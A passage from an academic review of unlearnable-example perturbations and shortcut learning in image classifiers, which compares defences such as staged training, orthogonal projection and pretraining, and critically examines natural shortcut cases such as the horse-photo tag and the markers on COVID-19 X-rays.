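With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, accuracy on clean images instead rose in the first few passes and then fell towards chance, and the features were most useful around the peak. The 58.73% for autoregressive noise therefore comes from a network partway through training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on this noise finished at 17.18%. The early rise fits the finding by Liu's team that protected images initially push a network in almost the same direction as clean ones.

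Dang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in larger networks and on CIFAR-100. They conclude that a network first learns both content and perturbation, and then gets trapped by the perturbation. To detect the moment this happens, they measure how tightly the network's features cluster by class. For classes $i$ and $j$, let $g_{ij}$ be the smallest distance between a point of one class and a point of the other. Let $m_i$ be the average distance of class $i$'s points from their centre, and $r_i$ the largest such distance. Their activation-cluster measure is

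$$\mathrm{ACM} = \text{average over pairs } i \neq j \text{ of } \frac{g_{ij}}{r_i m_i + r_j m_j}$$

The value is high when clusters are tight and far apart. The reasoning is that a perturbation is easier to learn than image content, so the classes separate suddenly once the network depends on the perturbation.

Dang and colleagues calculate this measure after t-SNE has reduced the features to two dimensions, and t-SNE doesn't preserve the gaps and cluster sizes that the formula compares. The result also depends on the scale of the plot. Suppose two classes have a gap of 10, average distances of 2 and largest distances of 4. The ratio is 10/(8 + 8), or 0.625. Doubling the size of the plot makes the ratio 20/(32 + 32), or 0.3125, although the clusters are no less distinct. A fixed alarm threshold, such as the 0.00026 that Dang and colleagues use, therefore has no meaning outside their setup.

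Their defence, progressive staged training, uses the measure as an alarm. After each pass, the program calculates it on 1,000 of the protected training images. If the value is too high, the program returns to the previous saved copy and slows down learning in the early layers. It multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$, out of $l$ layers, by

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\frac{i}{\beta\tau}-l\right)}$$

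where $\tau$ counts the alarms and $\beta$ is a setting, 0.5 for CIFAR-10. In a 20-layer network, the first alarm cuts the learning rate of layer 5 almost to zero, halves that of layer 10 and leaves layer 15 practically unchanged. With this setting the count stops at one, so the method in effect freezes the first half of the network soon after it has begun to learn.

This raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 18.43% to 82.11% with autoregressive noise and from 6.82% to 82.48% with adversarial examples, but only from 13.67% to 42.73% with synthetic patches. Adding random colour changes and greyscale conversion, then training all layers further, raised accuracy with the patches to 79.69%.

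These results are stronger evidence than those from deep feature reweighting that networks can learn content from protected images, because the training used no clean images. Dang and colleagues do suggest using about 20 clean images to choose the settings. But the results do not show that the alarm works. Staged training without the colour changes lowered accuracy on fully clean data from 92.41% to 82.43%. If the alarm had not gone off, the method would have been identical to ordinary training, so the alarm probably went off on clean data too. Freezing the early layers at a fixed time might work just as well.

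The useful features are also easily lost. When Dang and colleagues switched a rescued network back to ordinary training, its accuracy on clean images fell again. Standard remedies for overfitting didn't help. Against noise made to survive adversarial training, accuracy was 25.08% with dropout and about 22% with stronger weight decay. We would expect this, since a shortcut isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

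### Networks that start with useful features

Most people who train an image classifier start from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Li and colleagues tested whether protective perturbations still work in that case. They trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images and compared it with networks that started from random parameters.

| Training images | Random start | Pretrained start |
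|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Contrastive noise with the clustering term | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Noise made to survive adversarial training | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| BAIT, Li and colleagues' method | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The contrastive noise from Ren's team gave almost no protection against the pretrained network, which scored 84.10% after training on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. They found that error-minimising noise changed the pretrained network's parameters about as much as clean images did, but barely changed those of a randomly initialised network. Their explanation is that the pretrained features already connect the content to the label, so the noise is no longer the easiest way to predict it.

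BAIT is their countermeasure. It alternates between two goals, where $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $y^i$ is its label and $\delta^i$ is the noise for that class:

$$\text{network: minimise } L\big(f(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big) \qquad \text{noise: minimise } L\big(f(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big),\; i\neq j$$

BAIT's first goal simulates training a pretrained network on the protected images. Its second goal adds the bird noise to a truck image and adjusts the noise until the network classifies the truck as a bird. The noise is therefore optimised to pass the swap test on a network that already recognises trucks. The optimisation starts with the wrong class that the network ranks as most likely, then uses random classes, and finally uses the least likely class. Accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three.

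The new objective matters more than the pretrained network used to make the noise. When Li and colleagues generated ordinary error-minimising noise with a pretrained network, accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. But BAIT's noise is class-wise, so it is likely to be vulnerable to the projection method described below. Heavy JPEG compression also removes most of its effect. At quality 10, accuracy was 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way.

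Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that it matters which pretrained layers the trainer freezes. They froze two of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers at a time and trained the other two on protected CIFAR-10 images.

| Training images | Random start, nothing frozen | Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | Pretrained, first two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
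| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| Autoregressive perturbation | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

The middle column shows that a pretrained start isn't always enough. The early layers also began with good features there, but they could still change, and autoregressive noise ruined the network. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual starting rate for training from scratch, so their early layers may have stayed close to their pretrained state. Slow training could therefore explain some of the resistance they attribute to prior knowledge.

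The last column is consistent with Dang and colleagues' finding that good early layers protect a network better than good late ones. Wang, Ni and colleagues propose that pretrained early layers filter out the noise because they respond mainly to the coarse patterns that dominate natural images, while the noise is relatively strong in fine detail. In support, they report that an image's features with and without the noise had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks.

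That number is less informative than it looks. A typical CIFAR-10 image has pixel values around 0.5, and the noise is at most 0.031, so the two versions of the image have a similarity of about 0.998 before they enter the network. An ordinary network still finds the shortcut despite this similarity. The freezing experiment is much better evidence for the filter.

They then designed noise to get past it. While training the network used to make the noise, they added a penalty that keeps its early features similar to those of a fixed reference network on the clean image. The penalty compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature maps is active in the same places. This preserves the image's texture as the early layers represent it, so the noise has to act through the later layers.

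When a network's early layers were pretrained on ImageNet and frozen, this channel-level noise lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise and 64.05% for autoregressive noise. Accuracy was 12.34% when the network was trained from a random start, so the noise restores much of the protection but not all of it. Accuracy rose to 47.17% when the team used a network pretrained with extra emphasis on class information in its early layers. These figures aren't comparable with BAIT's 14.40%, because Li and colleagues let every layer change.

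### What the defences reveal about the shortcut

Some defences restore learning from random initialisation by damaging the shortcut more than the image content. Which defences work depends on how the perturbation encodes the label.

Adversarial training makes small changes to the training images that raise the network's loss. When the network relies on faint noise, the easiest way to do this is to cancel or imitate that noise, so the noise no longer reliably predicts the label. The changes are too small to remove content such as the shape of a truck.

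Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced, is simpler. They fit a linear classifier to the protected images, which gives one list of 3,072 weights per class. They then find ten perpendicular directions $Q$ that span these lists and remove them from every image:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

The result has no component in any direction the linear classifier used. A new network then trains on what remains. The table compares the two defences for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

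| Training images | No defence | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| One pixel | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Autoregressive perturbation | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |

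With class-wise error-minimising noise, removing ten directions out of 3,072 brings accuracy almost to the level of clean images treated in the same way, so practically the whole shortcut must lie in those directions. Autoregressive noise keeps its full effect under this treatment, as we would expect, because no weighted sum can detect its rule. Adversarial training, by contrast, works on autoregressive noise but fails on the single-pixel shortcut, which changes the pixel by far more than the training limit of 8/255.

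Subtracting each class's average image from its images removes the pattern they share, but it gave only 12.62% for the one-pixel shortcut. If every image in a class carries the pattern $v$ and the average clean image in that class is $\bar{x}$, subtraction turns $x+v$ into $x-\bar{x}$. Every image in the class now carries $-\bar{x}$, which is a new class-wise perturbation. Projection avoids this by treating all classes alike.

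Strong augmentation, meaning large random changes to the training images, can help show whether a shortcut depends on colour or fine detail. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, random crops and colour changes raised accuracy with autoregressive noise from 17.18% to 75.81%, but accuracy with error-maximising noise rose only to 56.96%. Dang and colleagues tested individual changes on noise made to survive adversarial training. Accuracy was 45.62% with random greyscale conversion, compared with 20.46% for brightness changes and 18.71% for hue changes, so that shortcut probably lies largely in differences between the colour channels.

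*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve older perturbations under seven defences. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, restored accuracy to between 78.91% and 81.58% for eleven of them, but accuracy was 43.31% for the twelfth, a class-wise blur. Blurring itself removes fine detail, so there is little added detail for compression to discard.

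Their own method, DUNE, combines fine noise with a uniform colour shift for each class. Testing the two parts separately shows what each defence removes:

| Part of DUNE in the training images | Greyscale conversion | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise only | 18.68% | 80.66% |
| Colour shift only | 70.93% | 47.25% |
| Both | 17.99% | 42.54% |

Greyscale conversion removes most of the colour code, and compression removes most of the fine noise. When an image has both, removing one leaves the other. The full method, which also averages over several networks when making the noise, limited accuracy to 28.88% under compression and 24.96% under adversarial training. The strongest defence, cleaning the images with a diffusion model, reached 57.49%. The colour shift is limited only by image-similarity scores, not by the usual 8/255 bound, so some of this resistance may come from a larger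 change to the image.

A successful defence shows that the protected images still contain learnable content, as expected when the change is so small, but not that a network trained without the defence had learned any of it. With class-wise error-minimising noise, projection restores accuracy to 89.98%, yet an ordinary network trained on the same images learns features that are worse than random.

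### What this means for heatmaps

A Grad-CAM heatmap is computed for one output score, so it can't show everything the network has learned. In a ResNet, the weight of each feature map comes directly from the last layer, which deep feature reweighting replaces, so the same features can produce very different heatmaps before and after reweighting.

Suppose a network has one feature map that responds to wheels and another that responds to the noise. On a protected truck image they are

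$$A^{\text{wheel}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^{\text{noise}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the last layer gives the wheel map a weight of 0 and the noise map a weight of 2 for "truck", the heat is 2 in every cell and the wheel is invisible. If a new last layer reverses the weights, the heat is 6 on the wheel and 0 elsewhere. The network's knowledge of wheels is the same in both cases. (The constant factor in the Grad-CAM weights makes no difference here.)

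A heatmap that misses the object can therefore come from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose features support nearly 70% accuracy, or from one trained on class-wise error-minimising noise, whose features are no better than random. To tell the two apart, a researcher can fit a new last layer on clean images, compare its accuracy with that of a random network, and remake the heatmap. If the heat moves onto the object, the features were already there, and the original map reflected how the old last layer weighted them.

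## Planted and natural shortcuts compared

Most shortcuts get into data by accident, so nobody knows in advance what they are. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature on one class. Protective perturbations are a deliberate version of the second kind. Three natural cases recur in this literature, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a lot.

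### Cows on grass

Yu and colleagues write that deep models fail to recognise cows when the grass background is removed. They cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which illustrates the problem with three photographs of cows and the labels a commercial recognition service gave them. The service recognised cows on a pasture but did badly with cows on a beach. This example doesn't remove the grass or include a heatmap, and three photographs can't separate the effect of the grass from that of other differences between them.

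The paper's measurements come from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically from a fixed position. The background at each site hardly changes, so a network could learn to connect a species with a place. The classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at sites it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new sites. When the team cropped the images to the animal, the errors were 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removes most of the background, but the error still more than doubled at new sites, so the background can't be the whole explanation. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same collection to test a model meant for unfamiliar regions, lists poor light, motion blur and animals very close to the camera among its difficulties. Any of these could vary between sites. Testing at new sites shows that the classifier transfers badly, but not which feature is responsible.

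### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local patterns as a long list of numbers. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

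In heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's heat was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. When the team edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse. The heatmap led the team to the shortcut, but the edits make the case convincing, because Clark and colleagues later found that watermarks attract heat whether or not a network depends on them. However, the edits are individual examples, not a count over the test set.

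Later papers often cite the tag as something neural networks learn, but the deep network in this study did not rely on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining, since ImageNet includes similar animals. That agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks resist many protective perturbations. The comparison between the two classifiers is imperfect because they were trained on different editions of the collection.

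The network did use another shortcut. The program made images square by repeating their border pixels, which for aeroplanes mostly produced a strip of plain blue sky. The team looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes but noticed that the network used these strips only when a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

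*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt the kind of training set behind several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicts the diagnosis perfectly, which makes this about as close as a training set with natural shortcuts can get to a fully protected one.

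The networks did well on new images from the sources they were trained on but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from the first set of sources, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem.

DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image corners, the diaphragm and the markers that distinguish left from right. Researchers can use such maps to decide what to test next, but can't determine from them how much the markers matter. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image.

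The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, 1,000 random patches of the same size were swapped. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the log odds, by 6.57. These effects are strong, but each number comes from a single image.

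The test at other hospitals is also limited, because it can't reveal a shortcut that works in both places. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so some of the performance that survived may also have come from shortcuts. Similarly, a network trained on protected images looks excellent if the test images carry the same kind of noise.

For natural shortcuts, a heatmap is sometimes nearly the only evidence. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) trained a network on another set of COVID-19 X-rays and found Grad-CAM heat mostly in the corners, often on text. They couldn't measure how much accuracy depended on the text because they had no test images free of shortcuts. They could measure the effect of planted shortcuts. Coloured dots that indicated the class lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from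 75.1% to 28.5%, and a second network that learned to disguise the dots brought it back to 70.5%.

### Shortcuts made of frequencies

Müller's team used a method that assumes the shortcut is small and local, but some natural shortcuts have no location. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, called frequencies, which differ in direction and fineness and each run across the whole image. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

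Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for sets of frequencies that act as shortcuts in a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the loss rose for each class, and kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most. When images contained only the frequencies kept for zebras, the network still recognised 80% of zebras, compared with 96% in full images. It also labelled 11.78% of the other images "zebra" when they were filtered in the same way.

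Those false alarms are hard to interpret. A network trained on images with altered textures recognised 98% of filtered Siamese cats, but it also labelled 54.67% of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. The network may have learned a shortcut, or heavily filtered images may differ so much from its training images that it puts most of them in one class. Stripes may also be a reasonable way to recognise a zebra. The team tested the network on pictures of horses, counting "zebra" as the correct answer, and it gave that answer only 2.86% of the time. They take this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, but a network should not label a horse as a zebra.

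Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a faster method that tests groups of frequencies together. Only window screens met the strictest threshold they discuss, which requires a network to recognise more than 90% of a class from about 5% of the frequencies. ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the window screens filtered to those frequencies but 66% of the originals. In general, classes with frequency shortcuts did better than others on corrupted photographs, which keep most of their texture, and worse on cartoons and paintings, which don't. By the definition used here, the same feature can be a shortcut for one intended use and a good feature for another.

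Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the clearest natural example in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. They studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. Networks relied mainly on a few of the coarsest patterns, which the team associates with shading and camera effects. Removing these patterns from both training and test images raised ordinary test accuracy by up to 10%, so the finer detail had been the better predictor. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%.

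They also report gains of up to 40% on images with artificial fog. But fog is itself a coarse pattern, and they removed the coarse patterns after adding it, so part of that gain must come from removing the fog rather than from what the network learned.

### Four properties side by side

The table compares these cases with two kinds of protective perturbation.

| Shortcut | Predicts the label | Easy to learn | Visible to people | Occupies a region |
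|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-wide protective noise | Perfectly, under full protection | Yes, even for small networks in most tests | No | No |
| One altered pixel | Almost perfectly | Yes | Only on close inspection | Yes |
| Grass behind cows | Often, but not measured | Probably | Yes | Yes, around the animal |
| Tag on horse photographs | A tag suggests a horse, but most horses have none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
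| Source of a COVID-19 X-ray | Perfectly | Yes | Partly | Markers do, other differences may not |
| Frequencies typical of zebras | Well | Yes, early in training | Yes, as stripes | No |
| Coarse patterns in texture images | Less well than fine detail | Yes | Partly, as shading | No |

Planted and natural shortcuts differ most in how well they predict the label. A classifier that used only the tag would miss four fifths of the horses, so it has to learn something else. The grouped heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier also used riders and the hurdles at horse shows. With full protection, the noise covers every case, so the network doesn't have to learn anything else. This may be why natural shortcuts usually weaken a model, while protective noise can reduce it to guessing.

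Visibility helps more with confirming a shortcut than with discovering it. Anyone could see the tags, but they went unnoticed for almost a decade because nobody studies thousands of photographs one by one. A person who suspects a tag can edit it out to check, but they can't do that with noise they can't see.

How much a heatmap can help depends on whether the shortcut has a location in the image, which is given in the region column. Heatmaps helped with the tag and the X-ray markers, which both have a location and could be edited afterwards. For zebra frequencies or coarse shading, the equivalent of a swap is to filter the image or, better, to retrain on filtered images, as Şirin and colleagues did.

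Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, applied the same measurement to planted and natural shortcuts. They treated a network's neurons as points, placed neurons with correlated activity close together, and looked for loops that persisted as they linked points further and further apart. They trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on each of six protected versions of CIFAR-10 and 70 on clean images, and found that the loops lasted longer in the networks trained on protected images. They also found differences between ordinary face classifiers and ones trained to rely less on gender. This hints at a shared mechanism, but the face classifiers also differed in training method, which could change the loops by itself.

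### Why networks prefer the easy feature

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that is sufficient for the task, even when other useful features are available. A possible mechanism is gradient starvation, a term from a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues. Once one feature has lowered the loss, little error remains to drive the learning of the others.

A model with two inputs shows how it works. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. In training, the shortcut is $a = 2y$ and the content is $b = y$, so both predict the label perfectly but the shortcut is twice as large. The model's score is $w_a a + w_b b$, and training minimises $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = 2w_a + w_b$ is the score multiplied by the label. Gradient descent raises the two weights at rates proportional to

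$$\frac{2}{1+e^{m}} \quad\text{for } w_a, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \quad\text{for } w_b$$

Both weights start at zero, and $w_a$ is always twice $w_b$. When they reach 2 and 1, $m$ is 5, and the shortcut supplies 4 of that. By then the rate for $w_b$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067, so learning has almost stopped. If the content had been the only input, a weight of 1 would give $m = 1$ and a rate of 0.27, which is 40 times as high, and the weight would keep growing.

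Now suppose that on clean images $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, because a photograph can slightly resemble either pattern by chance. The shortcut contributes 2 points in a random direction and the content 1 point in the right direction, so the shortcut decides every answer and accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If $a$ were zero on clean images, the model would get all of them right. Starvation therefore ruins accuracy only if the part of the model that detects the shortcut also responds to images without it.

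This account also applies to protective perturbations, even though the noise is much fainter than the photograph, because the relevant measure is a feature's size after the network has combined the pixels. In the separability proof, the photograph's contributions mostly cancel while the noise adds up, so the noise becomes the stronger signal. The noise is also often simple enough for a small filter or a weighted sum to detect, whereas a network needs many layers to learn to detect wheels and beaks.

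The explanation would be circular if "easy" just meant whichever feature the network ends up relying on, so "easy" has to be defined before training. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 with artificial images, making one class easier to distinguish by limiting it to a single frequency band. ResNet-18 learned this class first whether the band was the coarsest or the finest. An easy feature therefore need not be coarse, which fits with how well fine protective noise works.

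On this account, pretraining should reduce the shortcut's advantage, as it does with many protective perturbations. But the COVID-19 networks were pretrained on ImageNet and still learned shortcuts, perhaps because a network learns little about lung disease from ordinary photographs.

Starvation is a weaker explanation of what happens later in training. In the example, the content weight grows more slowly but never shrinks. With autoregressive noise, however, a network's useful features peaked early and then declined. Something must have overwritten them, which the simple version of the theory doesn't account for.

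When every training image is protected, the noise is both easy to learn and highly predictive of the label, so we also can't tell which property makes networks rely on it. The texture images separate the two, because networks relied on coarse patterns even though the fine detail predicted the label better. One could run the same test with planted noise by giving some images the noise of the wrong class, so that the noise is still easy to learn but less reliable than the content.

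### Is shortcut learning more widespread than believed?

Yu and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is more widespread than previously believed. Their experiments show that a wider range of features can act as shortcuts than the familiar examples suggest. A network will use an invisible pattern mixed in with good content if the pattern predicts the label. But the researchers or earlier attack methods put those patterns there, so we can't infer from these experiments how often anything similar occurs in ordinary data.

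Linear and two-layer models fit clean CIFAR-10 images poorly, which suggests that these images contain no shortcut comparable to the planted ones. They may contain weaker shortcuts, but not a near-perfect one that such small models could use.

The evidence from other natural data is mixed. Only one ImageNet class in 1,000 passed the strictest frequency test, although that search favored speed over thoroughness and may have missed others. Şirin and colleagues found coarse-pattern shortcuts in all the texture-driven tasks they examined. Neither study found an invisible feature that predicted every label.

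Such a feature would have to be present in almost every image of a class, since even a modest share of clean images makes a network learn content. That is unlikely when all classes come from the same source, but much more likely when each comes from a different one, as with the COVID-19 X-rays, because cameras, compression and processing can all leave traces too faint to see. Zhu and colleagues' detection test with very small networks would be an easy way to screen such collections, because it doesn't require a guess about what the shortcut looks like.
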